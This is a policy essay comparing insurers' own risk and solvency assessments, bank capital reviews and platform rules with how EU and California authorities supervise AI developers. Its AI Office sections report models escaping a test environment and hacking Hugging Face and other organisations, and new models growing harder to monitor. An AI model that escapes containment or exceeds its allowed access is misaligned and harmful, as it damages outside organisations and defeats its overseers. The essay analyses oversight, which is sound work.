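On a first reading, the supervisor checks that the report is complete, that the board approved it and that its figures agree with the insurer's other filings. It then compares the forecasts in last year's report with what happened. If the insurer forecast growth of 5% and grew by 20%, the supervisor has some reason to doubt this year's forecast.

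The supervisor also holds the ORSAs of the other insurers on that coast. Suppose three of them assume a worse storm, which would cost this insurer €60 million. The reinsurer would still pay only €20 million, so own funds would fall to 160 − 3 − 40 = €117 million and the ratio to 123%, which is legal but below the board's own limit of 130%. Overall solvency needs would rise to €166.5 million, €6.5 million more than the company has. The insurer could not make this comparison itself, because it never sees its competitors' ORSAs.

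The insurer may still be right despite the comparison, since its houses may stand on higher ground. So the supervisor asks which storm model the staff used, who settled on €45 million and whether any director questioned it. It may then meet the board and the people responsible for risk management and the actuarial function. It makes sense to meet the head of risk without the chief executive present.

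If the answers don't settle the matter, inspectors can visit. They can trace a figure back to its source by checking the addresses of the insured houses, rerunning the storm calculation and reading the board's minutes. Inspections take a lot of staff time, so supervisors tend to save them for large insurers or cases where they suspect a specific problem.

The supervisor then writes to the insurer with its findings. A useful letter separates required changes from suggestions and gives a deadline for each required change. This one might require the insurer to rerun its plan with the €60 million storm within three months and have the board decide whether to buy more reinsurance. The letter has legal force because Article 36 requires that supervisors have the power to make insurers remedy the weaknesses they find. The following year, the supervisor can begin by checking whether the insurer made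 the required changes.

### Why a higher ORSA figure does not raise the capital requirement

The supervisor cannot simply order the coastal insurer to hold €166.5 million. The insurer's SCR at the end of the plan is €95 million. It needs €166.5 million to keep a ratio of 130% after one particular storm, and €28.5 million of that is needed only because the board prefers 130% to 100%. If supervisors turned such figures into legal requirements, the board could cut its requirement by €28.5 million by lowering its limit to 100%, and the most cautious insurers would face the highest requirements.

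Article 37 allows a capital add-on only in these cases:

- The insurer's risks differ significantly from the assumptions of the standard formula.
- Its internal model misses some quantifiable risks, and the insurer has failed to correct the model in reasonable time.
- Its governance falls so far short of the rules that it cannot manage its risks properly, and other measures are unlikely to fix this soon enough.
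- It uses certain special adjustments or transitional rules whose assumptions do not suit its business.

Where the standard formula is the problem, the supervisor must also consider an internal model. It can impose the add-on if requiring a model would be inappropriate or has not worked, or while the insurer is developing one. The add-on must be large enough to restore the 99.5% standard. If the inspectors establish that this would take an SCR of €110 million, the add-on would be €15 million, and the insurer's own funds of €160 million would still exceed the new requirement. The ORSA gave the supervisor a reason to investigate, but the supervisor must justify the add-on with evidence about the SCR.

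In the preamble to its directive, the European Union calls the capital add-on a last resort for when other measures are ineffective or inappropriate. It stays in place until the insurer has dealt with the cause. An insurer with serious governance failures must make every effort to correct them, whereas one whose risks don't fit the standard formula may keep its add-on for years.

Supervisors rarely impose capital add-ons. According to EIOPA's annual reports, roughly twenty of nearly 3,000 insurers (less than 1%) had one in the regime's first years. The low number is hard to interpret. Supervisors may be reluctant to use a measure that insurers can challenge in court, or a letter may usually be enough to get an insurer to raise capital or buy reinsurance. The directive's preamble also explains that the "exceptional" circumstances required for an add-on are those of each insurer, so the word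 does not limit how many add-ons a supervisor can impose.

An AI authority should copy this separation between the company's own estimate and the legal consequence. A high estimate should lead to questions and tests, and any restriction should depend on what the authority finds. AI law has no equivalent of the SCR, though, so it would have to specify the grounds for each stronger measure.

### What the EU AI Office can do

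The European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm page *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission can also fine a company just for refusing a request for information, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), and its powers apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based.

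The articles of the Act follow a similar order to insurance supervision:

- **Article 91** covers requests for information. According to the official summary in the European Commission's *Article 91*, the AI Office may first open a structured dialogue with the company. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, what the Commission wants and the deadline.
- **Article 92** lets the Commission evaluate a model if the information it has received is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel.
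- **Article 93** lets it request measures to comply with the Act or, after an evaluation raises serious concerns, to reduce a risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the recall power was for "extreme cases", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). He also told developers it was "high time" they got their house in order.

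On paper, the AI Office could therefore do most of what an insurance supervisor does. The main difference is that an insurance supervisor must review every insurer regularly, even if nothing has gone wrong, while the AI Act only says that the AI Office "may" monitor compliance. Nothing requires it to examine each Model Report at a minimum frequency.

The AI Office would also need enough staff to review the reports. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* counts 40 people working on AI safety across the whole office, based on a reply by Commissioner Henna Virkkunen. Pour Demain, a non-profit, judged the projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's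 *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

Whether 36 people are enough depends on the work they have to do. If a thorough evaluation took six people three months, the whole unit could do 24 a year. That might cover the leading developers' main models, but it would leave nobody to read the reports, follow up on unanswered questions or visit the companies.

### The first requests for information

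The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies. He describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. Companies whose models pose systemic risk got additional questions about their duties. Virkkunen confirmed to Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that this was the first use of the new powers and that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that they went to dozens of companies.

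The office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build products on other developers' models. These could matter as much as the formal requests, because they bring in information the developer did not choose to send.

The EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions in the autumn about incidents in which their models had hacked other organisations. It had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.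 These questions are the closest AI authorities have come so far to the written questions that follow an ORSA.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson responded that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). More than three months had passed since the first requests. That pace would be ordinary in insurance, but an AI developer may have replaced the model in question by the time an authority reaches a conclusion.

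The Commission also has limited means of checking the replies. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders in which three civil society groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to verify such claims, for example about computing power and test results.

### What the authorities knew about the Hugging Face incident

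In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and informed the AI Office, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026).

The office therefore heard about the incident from the company afterwards. No authority appears to have said publicly that it knew about the test beforehand or had examined how well OpenAI had contained it. The AI Office could not have forced OpenAI to explain its precautions, because the office's powers began only on 2 August. OpenAI may have told California something relevant in a summary about internal use, but those summaries are confidential.

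Bastians and Herbosch conclude that OpenAI had to report this incident under the AI Act, but developers may not have to report future ones. Much of the legal doubt comes from the Act's exemption for research. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the case as a test of whether the law applies at all to models that escape from testing.

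An insurance supervisor reviews the whole company, so it can usually ask about a risky investment without first proving that the investment is part of the insurance business. Requiring AI developers to assess all their activities would similarly avoid arguments about where research ends.

Such an assessment may not have prevented the break-in. A reverse stress test that started from "one of our models has hacked another company" would have led quickly to the cybersecurity tests, since these involve models attempting attacks. An authority could then have asked who had checked the containment and how soon anyone would notice an escape. But OpenAI might have confidently replied that its containment was sound, and a small team of officials might have accepted that.

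What happened next makes a stronger case for earlier supervision. Anthropic reported that one of its models had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed on 18 September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies. If one insurer discovered a dangerous gap in a standard reinsurance contract, its supervisor would ask other insurers to check their contracts. An AI authority in regular contact with every developer could have done the same within days of OpenAI's disclosure, but the AI Office made its first formal requests about a month later.

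### What California can do with a summary

Cal OES, the emergency office that receives developers' summaries about internal use, has much weaker powers. It can read a summary and ask the company about it, but SB 53 does not expressly let it demand the underlying assessment, inspect the company or order a change. The Attorney General can sue a company that breaks the law, but that helps little if a summary is truthful and the risk it describes is too high.

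The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published a study of California's SB 53 in November. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and on government bodies to verify their claims. The aim is to produce evidence for later policy without fixing rules too early. They think California must now build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also stress early decisions about implementation, such as how much detail a framework needs and which incident reports officials should handle first.

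So far, the state relies on developers' own accounts of internal use much more than it checks them. The study's contributors have close ties to the field. One author has since joined Cal OES, another has joined Anthropic, and one adviser now works at OpenAI. These ties are a reason to read the study's recommendations with some care, though it is encouraging that Cal OES is hiring people who know the law this well.

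Two new California laws should increase the number of people available to do the checking. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, who assess compliance with state law, and sets standards for their independence and integrity. The governor has ordered state agencies to fast-track both. A registry makes auditors easier to find and harder to impersonate, but it does not require developers to hire one.

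Governor Newsom's November recommendations would go further. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would report more incidents and prepare verified ways of shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap the development and use of AI that designs its own successors. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote the recommendations after consulting four outside experts and Cal OES. They still need legislation, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so whether they take effect depends on his successor and the legislature.

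| Step | Insurance supervisor | EU AI Office | Cal OES today | California's November proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular review of each company | Required | Optional | Not required for summaries | Independent testers at every stage |
| Demand further information | Yes | Yes | No express power | More incident reporting |
| Examine for itself | Inspections | Model evaluations | No express power | Mainly through independent testers |
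| Order a remedy | Yes | Yes | No | Baseline standards |
| Strongest measure | Withdraw the licence | Recall the model, or a fine | None; the Attorney General can sue | Emergency shutdown |

The power to shut a model down is worth having, but officials will hesitate to use it because it could cut off millions of customers who have done nothing wrong. If their only other option is to write letters, they will mostly do that. Insurance supervisors have an intermediate option, the capital add-on, which costs the company money, is proportionate to the problem and ends when the company has fixed it.

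An AI authority could attach similar conditions to internal use. If a developer's staff can review 3,000 code changes a week and its agents make 5,000, the authority could limit the agents to 3,000 until the developer shows that it has another way to check the rest that works. Customers would not notice the limit, but it would slow the developer's research enough to make the fix urgent.

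## What supervisors found wrong with insurers' ORSAs

Insurance supervisors began publishing complaints about ORSAs before Solvency II took full effect in 2016. Their reviews come from different countries, and several don't state how many reports they covered, but they describe many of the same faults. Anyone judging an AI developer's self-assessment could start by looking for these faults.

### The reviews since 2015

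EIOPA (2017) carried out the broadest review, drawing on assessments by the national supervisors. EIOPA's *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA)* (2018), a presentation to Irish actuaries, dates the findings to the end of 2016. Most insurers had made good progress with the ORSA process, although small ones had more trouble with their ORSA policies and the quality of their data. Bernardino, who was EIOPA's chairman when he wrote *Learning lessons from Solvency II*, says there that boards were not involved enough and that some insurers left out material risks. He adds that insurers relied too much on the standard formula and needed to improve their stress tests and reverse stress tests.

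Most of these problems had appeared before. Insurers had produced trial assessments in 2014, and the Central Bank of Ireland's *Forward Looking Assessment of Own Risks* (2015) criticised some boards for acting only as a "reviewer". It also found that insurers relied very heavily on the standard formula or an internal model, and that some reports omitted significant risks such as cyberattacks or damage to reputation. In November 2016, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) wrote to its smallest insurers after reading a sample of their ORSAs. Barnett Waddingham's *A practical approach to meeting ORSA feedback suggestions for insurers*, a consultancy's advice on that letter, discusses many of the same problems.

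Germany's supervisor, BaFin, followed in October 2017 with *ORSA Reports*, by which time most German insurers had filed two reports and some three. Its later spot checks, described in *How insurers can get stress tests right* (2020), concentrated on stress tests. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Insurance Newsletter* (2021) covers a desk review of ORSAs from the country's more important insurers, most of which had a well-established process by then.

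The most precise figures come from outside the EU. The Isle of Man Financial Services Authority's *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment Thematic Report and Feedback* (2024) is based on a questionnaire answered by 93 low-impact insurers and the authority's closer examination of ten of them.

Supervisors criticised weak stress tests over the longest period, from EIOPA's review in 2017 to the Isle of Man's in 2024. They also kept criticising insurers' heavy reliance on the standard formula. They criticised boards less in the later reviews, but that could be because insurers have learned what to write about their boards.

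### Stress tests that never hurt

In BaFin's spot checks, many stress tests had no material effect on the insurer's results. Many insurers did not evaluate the test results, or wrote only a stock phrase such as "no material impact". They rarely combined a market shock with a rise in claims, and only occasionally ran a reverse stress test. In Ireland, some reverse stress tests threatened neither the SCR nor the lower Minimum Capital Requirement, which defeats their purpose. In the Isle of Man, 29% of insurers ran no reverse stress tests.

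Managers may pick mild events because severe ones are hard to define, not only because they want a comfortable answer. *ORSA Schweiz* (2018), a survey of 36 Swiss insurers, found that the hardest task for most types of insurer was to define a scenario that could destroy the company. Many respondents thought such scenarios too abstract and unrealistic. They often combined two milder ones, or kept raising the stress until the company failed on paper. That produces a number without a believable account of how the company would fail, so a board has little reason to act on it.

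A reader can check the severity of the stress tests with simple arithmetic. At the end of its plan, with reinsurance, the coastal insurer has own funds of €157 million and an SCR of €95 million. If the SCR stays the same, the insurer can lose €33.5 million before it reaches the board's limit of 130%, and €62 million before it reaches the SCR. If the worst event in its report costs €10 million, the board learns almost nothing from the tests. In a reverse stress test that defines failure as falling below the SCR, the insurer has to find an event that costs it more than €62 million. For a single storm, that means total damage of more than €82 million, because the reinsurer pays €20 million.

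An insurer with plenty of capital may survive every plausible event, so its tests are not necessarily poor if they show no breach. BaFin therefore asks insurers to explain why they chose each scenario, to test several degrees of severity, and to consider what else could go wrong when the ratio remains adequate. If a plausible scenario would take the insurer below its SCR, the report must state possible remedies.

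The better German reports also showed own funds and the SCR separately. Suppose the coastal insurer loses €25 million in a crisis and sells its riskiest investments, which reduces its SCR to €80 million. Its ratio is still 165%, although it has lost a sixth of its capital. An AI developer could hide a similar problem if it reported only an overall risk rating, since a new restriction on customers might offset a failure in its internal monitoring.

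### Boards that approve without challenge

All 93 insurers in the Isle of Man said their boards had steered the assessment and challenged the results. Some boards surely had, but it is impossible to tell which ones when every insurer gives the same answer. BaFin found that German insurers often just asserted in their reports that senior management had done its duty, with few details of what it had contributed or which strategic decisions the company had tested in the ORSA.

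Problems often start when people outside the company write its ORSA. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) observes in its *Thematic note on how to build a risk-based solvency (RBS) regime* (2026) that a first ORSA takes so much work that insurers often outsource it, which can stop them building their own expertise. In an international group, head office may write most of it, as seems to have happened with some of the Irish trial reports. Directors then receive a report on risks that nobody in their own company has thought through.

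Minutes that record only that the board "discussed and approved" the ORSA are a warning sign. A reader should look for at least one decision that changed because of the board's questions. The PRA (2016) suggests keeping a log of key decisions and a list of follow-up actions assigned to named people. It also encourages an "ORSA dashboard", a short visual summary with current figures that lets the board revisit its decisions during the year. Some Irish insurers include in their ORSA report a record of the board's challenges and the resulting actions, which the Central Bank of Ireland found useful.

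Another check is to compare the report with last year's. The IAIS notes that supervisors may require insurers to submit the report with tracked changes. If little has changed except the dates and figures, the staff probably updated the old document without reconsidering the risks.

ORSA results should also affect what the insurer does. The Dutch central bank, DNB, examined the reinsurance policies of five small and medium-sized insurers, according to Houthoff's *DNB identifies shortcomings in reinsurance policies of small and medium-sized non-life insurers*. Three could not demonstrate that their reinsurance matched their risk appetite, and some had no clear link between their ORSA scenarios and their reinsurance policy. The coastal insurer would have a similar problem if it calculated a €41 million shortfall in its ORSA but still renewed its old reinsurance contract.

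### Reliance on the standard formula

The standard formula is convenient because an insurer has to calculate it anyway. Barnett Waddingham observes that a very small insurer can easily conclude that any other method would be disproportionate. That may be true of the calculation, but the insurer still has to compare the formula with its own risks. In the Isle of Man, every insurer required to do so concluded that there was no material difference, though a common formula probably doesn't suit them all. Of all insurers there, 48% had not considered the capital they might need beyond the regulatory requirement.

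An estimate of overall solvency needs is worth questioning if it exactly equals the SCR or has no stated confidence level. BaFin found the second fault in many reports. A board that reads "we need €151.5 million" has to know how bad a year that amount would cover. BaFin also wanted insurers to estimate the capital they might need for risks outside the formula, for example by working out how a scandal would affect sales and costs.

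Some German insurers had found that the formula understated one risk and overstated another, but they offset the differences and concluded that the total was about right. BaFin accepts this only under strict conditions, because errors of equal size may not cancel out. Suppose the coastal insurer's current SCR of €100 million comes from €80 million for storms and €60 million for investments. The two risks are unrelated, so the formula squares the amounts, adds the squares and takes the square root. If the true figures are €100 million and €40 million, the correct total is €108 million, even though each figure was wrong by €20 million, because the larger risk counts for more when the formula combines them.

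### Smaller signs of a poor assessment

The reviews also describe faults that a reader can spot quickly. The supervisors mostly don't explain these faults, so this table gives likely causes.

| Sign in the report | Likely cause | What the supervisor wanted |
|---|---|---|
| An autumn ORSA uses figures from last year's accounts | Staff already have those figures | More recent data; BaFin considered setting a maximum age |
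| The company changed a great deal but did no early ORSA | Vague triggers, or managers who preferred to wait | The results of every early ORSA, even if the suspected change proved immaterial (BaFin) |
| Forecasts appear without assumptions | Staff copied them from the budget | The assumptions, the target solvency ratio and the reasons for it (BaFin) |
| The parent company will help in a crisis | It has always helped before | A test of whether it could, and of what happens if it can't (Central Bank of Ireland) |
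| Long passages describe the law and the risk management system | They fill space and look thorough | Their removal (BaFin) |

Few of the Irish insurers had compared their old forecasts with what happened. The Central Bank of Ireland did so for a sample and found that the insurers tended to overestimate their future SCR and underestimate their future own funds. These errors were on the safe side, since solvency ratios turned out better than predicted. But they could still lead a board to reject a sound plan, and directors who notice the pattern may start to ignore the warnings.

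Several of these supervisory reviews relied mainly on reports or questionnaires, although EIOPA told actuaries in its 2018 presentation that the process counts, "not the end report". Reviewers who work from documents can miss a good discussion that nobody wrote down or be misled by a well-written account of a poor one. IAIS adds that supervisors' staff may not fully understand what an ORSA is for, which makes their reviews inconsistent.

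### Does guidance make the assessment less the company's own?

Each of these reviews ends with requests for more detail, but insurers have objected that detailed guidance makes the assessment less their own. The insurers' trade body argued this when EIOPA consulted on how supervisors should treat ORSAs during the COVID-19 pandemic, and many of the Swiss insurers surveyed in 2018 made the same criticism of their supervisor. EIOPA's *Consultation on the Supervisory Statement on ORSA in the context of COVID-19* accepts that there has to be a balance between the insurer's "own exercise" and clear expectations. EIOPA still issued the statement in July 2021.

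Some evidence supports the insurers. In the German reports that described the legal requirements at length and then asserted that the company had met them, insurers seem to have copied the rules back to their supervisor, and more rules would give them more to copy. In the Isle of Man, a number of insurers justified their forecast period only by citing the local code, and a significant number had the same target ratio of 150%.

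But, as with climate scenarios, insurers left many of these things out when they were free to choose. For example, just over half of the Isle of Man insurers looked only one year ahead. Smaller Swiss insurers asked for clearer rules, while others complained of interference. Supervisors also mostly asked for reasons and evidence, which only the company can supply. A supervisor who asks an insurer why it chose a €45 million storm, rather than telling it to use a €60 million one, leaves the choice with the insurer.

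Guidance can therefore specify the questions firmly and leave most of the answers open. DNB (2023) does roughly this. It prescribes no form for the report but lists subjects that every report must cover. IAIS describes supervisors who give small insurers a template at first and drop it as the reports improve. AI developers need a template less, because they are few and can afford specialists, but they would need to know from the start that "no material impact" is not an acceptable answer.

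### Do ORSAs change decisions or prevent failures?

The evidence on this is thin. IAIS describes many benefits of the ORSA but does not measure them, and the Swiss surveys rely on what insurers say about themselves.

The first survey, *ORSA Schweiz* (Zeier Röschmann, Barth and colleagues, 2017), covered 36 insurers soon after Switzerland introduced its own ORSA requirement. Most had the process in place, but it had little influence on decisions. Respondents saw better cooperation between departments but little or no improvement in product development or the choice of risks to insure. Most could not say how inaccurate their solvency forecast for the third year might be.

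A year later, about half the insurers reported that the ORSA had changed their strategy and planning processes, and two-thirds considered it a real benefit to the company. A minority called it essentially a compliance exercise. Health insurers had changed their risk tolerance and investments, while reinsurers had changed little, probably because they already did most of this work.

This is encouraging, but most respondents in 2018 ran risk management or finance, so many were judging their own work. The answers were anonymous and the samples small, so the improvement could partly reflect a different mix of companies. Companies may also have changed their planning process without changing their decisions.

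It is even harder to tell whether ORSAs prevent failures. Suppose six of 3,000 insurers would fail in an average year without the ORSA, and the ORSA prevents two of those failures. If the ORSA did nothing and failures were independent, four or fewer insurers would still fail in about 29% of years. More years of data would reduce the role of chance, but Solvency II introduced the ORSA and new capital rules at the same time for every insurer it covers, so there is no comparable group without the ORSA.

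Some insurers have failed while subject to the requirement. Romania's supervisor withdrew the licences of City Insurance in 2021 and Euroins Romania in 2023, both large motor insurers. Their ORSAs are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether they contained no warning or the boards ignored one. Supervisors could find out by comparing a failed insurer's last few ORSAs with the causes of its failure, and could publish the lessons without revealing much about any company still in business.

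An AI authority could collect better evidence from the beginning. It could have the developer record, before each assessment, how it intends to settle its most important pending decisions, such as whether to let agents approve code changes, and afterwards what it decided and why. If the decisions never differed from the original intentions over several years, the authority would have good reason to suspect that the assessment had become a formality.

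## Self-assessment rules in other countries and industries

Solvency II required every insurer to start conducting an ORSA at the same time, so evidence on whether self-assessment works has to come partly from elsewhere. American insurers, banks, large online platforms and chemical plants must also assess their own risks. The rules differ on who must do the assessment, who reads it and what happens if the result is bad.

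### The American ORSA

In the United States, the states regulate insurance. Their commissioners draft model laws together in the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), and each legislature decides whether to adopt them. NAIC's *Risk Management and Own Risk and Solvency Assessment Model Act* (2012) requires an ORSA at least once a year and after any significant change in an insurer's risks. Washington State, for example, adopted it as a separate chapter of its insurance law.

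The model act exempts an insurer that writes less than $500 million of premiums a year if its group writes less than $1 billion, so a small insurer in a large group is not exempt. The commissioner can still require an ORSA from an exempt insurer, for instance if it is in financial trouble. AI laws that exempt developers below a revenue threshold could give regulators the same power.

The insurer sends its commissioner a summary report on its risk management, main risks and capital. The chief risk officer or a similar executive signs a statement that, to the best of their knowledge, the company applies the process described in the report and has given a copy to the board or a board committee. The statement doesn't cover the results. The act doesn't require the board to approve the report, and it requires much less of boards than the European rules do.

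American confidentiality rules are stricter than Europe's. The ORSA report is exempt from public records laws, and nobody can subpoena it or use it as evidence in a private lawsuit, although the commissioner may use it in regulatory or legal action. American managers who play down a danger are therefore less likely than European ones to have to explain it in court after the insurer fails. *Own Risk Solvency Assessment (ORSA)*, a paper from the insurers' trade body NAMIC, lists these protections among NAMIC's conditions for not opposing the act in a state, along with the size thresholds and each company's freedom to assess its risks in its own way.

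The act's only penalty is a daily fine for filing late without just cause. The commissioner relies on ordinary examinations to deal with a poor assessment. The power to intervene when capital runs low comes from a separate risk-based capital formula, whose thresholds, according to NAIC, "enable regulatory intervention". The American ORSA informs the supervisor but does not set those thresholds.

Insurers and regulators both have complaints about the resulting reports. NAIC's *Financial Condition (E) Committee August 14, 2026, Minutes* (2026) include the 25 responses to a survey of insurers, trade bodies, regulators and NAIC's own staff. One respondent had heard from other health insurers that reports ran from a few pages to more than 500, often with little relation to the company's size or complexity. Regulators rarely let a company remove anything it had once included, so reports kept growing.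 Another respondent complained that some insurers had cut large amounts of material because the document was called a "summary". A third had seen insurers describe a whole risk in a phrase such as "interest rate risk".

Twenty-five responses can't show how common these problems are, but an AI authority could easily prevent the first one by telling each developer every year which parts of its last report it may drop.

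The commissioners revised their guidance manual in July 2026. The new edition, for December, clarifies that insurers should summarise how each material risk contributes to the total capital they need, now and over the business plan. One survey respondent had already called such a breakdown extremely labor-intensive and of minimal value beyond the report itself. The regulators answered that a total is much more informative when they can see which risks account for it. Their reasoning seems right, and it applies equally to an AI developer that reports only an overall rating of "low".

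The NAIC also scheduled a peer review for August 2026 in which regulators from other states would evaluate six states' work on ORSAs. California, New York and Illinois will soon all receive similar summaries about the internal use of AI models, and they could review each other's work on them with little effort.

### An ORSA before a capital formula

Insurance supervisors around the world share a standard for these rules, Insurance Core Principle 16. Under Standard 16.10, supervisors should require insurers to perform an ORSA regularly.

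IAIS's *Peer review of enterprise risk management for solvency purposes* (2024) assesses 67 authorities against the association's principle on enterprise risk management. On standard 16.10, which covers the ORSA requirement, 64% got the top rating and 28% got the bottom one, "Not Observed". Several authorities neither required insurers to perform an ORSA nor stated that they expected one. The ratings rely on the authorities' own answers and a desktop review, and fewer than half of the association's members took part, so the true share of authorities without an ORSA requirement could well be higher.

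About 19 of the 67 authorities (28%) failed the basic ORSA standard, but only one was rated "Not Observed" for the principle as a whole. About 18 must therefore have failed the standard and still received a better overall rating, because the principle contains 16 standards and they did well enough on others.

IAIS argued in July 2026 that an ORSA can work before anyone has a good capital formula, which is the more relevant point for AI. A supervisor can start with mock assessments, then require the parts on governance and risk identification, and add projections and stress tests later. The reports show which risks companies consider largest and what protection they already hold, and the supervisor can use this information to design a formula. In some countries the supervisor can rely on persuasion and needs no new legal power. The whole process often takes several years.

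Peru, the note's main example, doesn't really test the idea. The pilot ORSA that its insurers completed in 2024 made companies easier to compare, but it relied on a capital measure from the start. Insurers used the country's existing risk-based capital model as their main framework and as a reference for their risk limits. They ran one scenario with that model and another in which they could use their own models, and they tested four changes in interest rates. They applied their own models mainly to a single risk, that of changes in the extra interest that borrowers pay over safe bonds.

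### Banks and their capital requirements

Banks in the EU carry out an internal capital adequacy assessment process (ICAAP), in which they estimate the capital they need for all their risks. The supervisor reviews this process every year, along with the bank's governance, business model and liquidity, and then sets a Pillar 2 requirement, a binding amount of capital for that bank on top of the general minimum. Large banks normally have their own Pillar 2 requirement, while insurers rarely get a capital add-on.

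The European Central Bank's *Aggregated results of the 2025 SREP* (2025) covers 105 banks under its direct supervision. The average Pillar 2 capital requirement is about 2.1% of risk-weighted assets, which count riskier loans more heavily. For a bank with €100 billion of such assets, that is €2.1 billion. The ECB added 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to the requirements of six banks that had made too little progress in managing loans to heavily indebted companies. That would be €100 million to €200 million for a bank of the same size. AI authorities have no measured consequence of this kind to impose.

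If a supervisor adds a bank's own risk estimate to its capital requirement, the bank has a reason to estimate low. Suppose two identical banks could each need €3 billion for a risk that is hard to model, but one reports €3 billion and the other €2 billion. The less candid bank would be allowed to hold €1 billion less capital. The supervisor therefore has to form its own view of the risk, which takes far more staff than reading reports.

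Binding requirements haven't made the assessments uniformly good either. In 2025, when European banks had been producing ICAAPs for well over a decade, the ECB was still ordering banks to improve the stress tests in them. It also had concerns about the quality of the banks' capital planning and the reliability of their projections.

According to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes results of 2026 geopolitical risk reverse stress test*, the ECB's 2026 test required each bank to design a severe but plausible geopolitical scenario that would reduce its ratio of top-quality capital by three percentage points. Most banks produced meaningful simulations, though the ECB again found weaknesses in their stress testing.

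Fixing the loss in advance stops a bank from choosing a harmless scenario, but the bank might still survive the scenario it chooses. In mid-2025, the average capital ratio was 16.1%, and banks needed 11.2% to meet their requirements and the supervisor's guidance for 2026. A bank with those figures would still have 13.1% after the test's loss of 3 percentage points. An AI authority could fix the outcome instead of the loss, by telling every developer to assume that someone has stolen its best model and to work out how that could have happened.

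### What investigators found after banks failed

The British bank HBOS failed in October 2008. The FCA and PRA's *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015) describes a fairly simple bank that many people regarded as a success until shortly before it failed. Its profits had grown by more than 10% in all but one of the years up to 2006. Its board failed to challenge a strategy that relied on continuous growth, and the bank had lent badly and depended on funding that could dry up. The two regulators blame the managers for having no strategy that could cope with a change in conditions, not for failing to predict the financial crisis.

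The Financial Services Authority (FSA), the supervisor at the time, had identified several of the main risks before 2005 but failed to make sure that HBOS dealt with them. The FCA and PRA also found that the FSA was too reactive in assessing risk, put too few resources into supervising large banks, and paid too little attention to loan quality and liquidity while the economy was doing well. International capital standards were inadequate and there were none for liquidity, so HBOS's capital requirement was a poor guide to its risk.

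The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 is a more direct warning about self-assessment. The Federal Reserve's review, published seven weeks later, found that the bank had failed its own liquidity stress tests. The bank had also changed the assumptions in its risk measurements in ways that made the risks look smaller, without fully addressing the risks themselves. For example, it assumed that customers would keep their deposits for longer, which reduced the measured risk from rising interest rates even though the bank held the same bonds as before. Supervisors had seen many of the weaknesses but acted too slowly.

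In this case the self-assessment gave a warning, and the managers adjusted it. An AI developer could do the same by changing its estimate of how often attackers get past a filter. A simple defence is to make the company report every change of assumption that improves its result, along with the result without that change. European insurers already have to show their solvency with and without certain special adjustments.

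Regulators published the HBOS report seven years after the bank failed, partly because they had to wait for related enforcement investigations. The Federal Reserve's faster reporting is a better model for AI.

### Online platforms under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, they must assess the systemic risks from the design, operation and use of their services, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. They must then reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. The Act has no equivalent of a capital requirement and sets no numerical limit on risk.

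A platform must also assess these risks before it introduces a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. The Commission enforced this rule early, opening proceedings against TikTok in April 2024 because the company had launched TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users for watching videos, in France and Spain without assessing the risks first. TikTok suspended the rewards within days, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU. The Commission could rely on the missing assessment, which was much quicker than proving that the app had made anyone addicted.

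The platform chooses and pays an independent auditor, who checks its compliance every year. If the auditor's opinion isn't fully positive, the platform has a month to respond to the recommendations and must justify any it rejects. Within three months of receiving the audit report, the platform publishes it with its risk assessment, and may remove confidential information from both.

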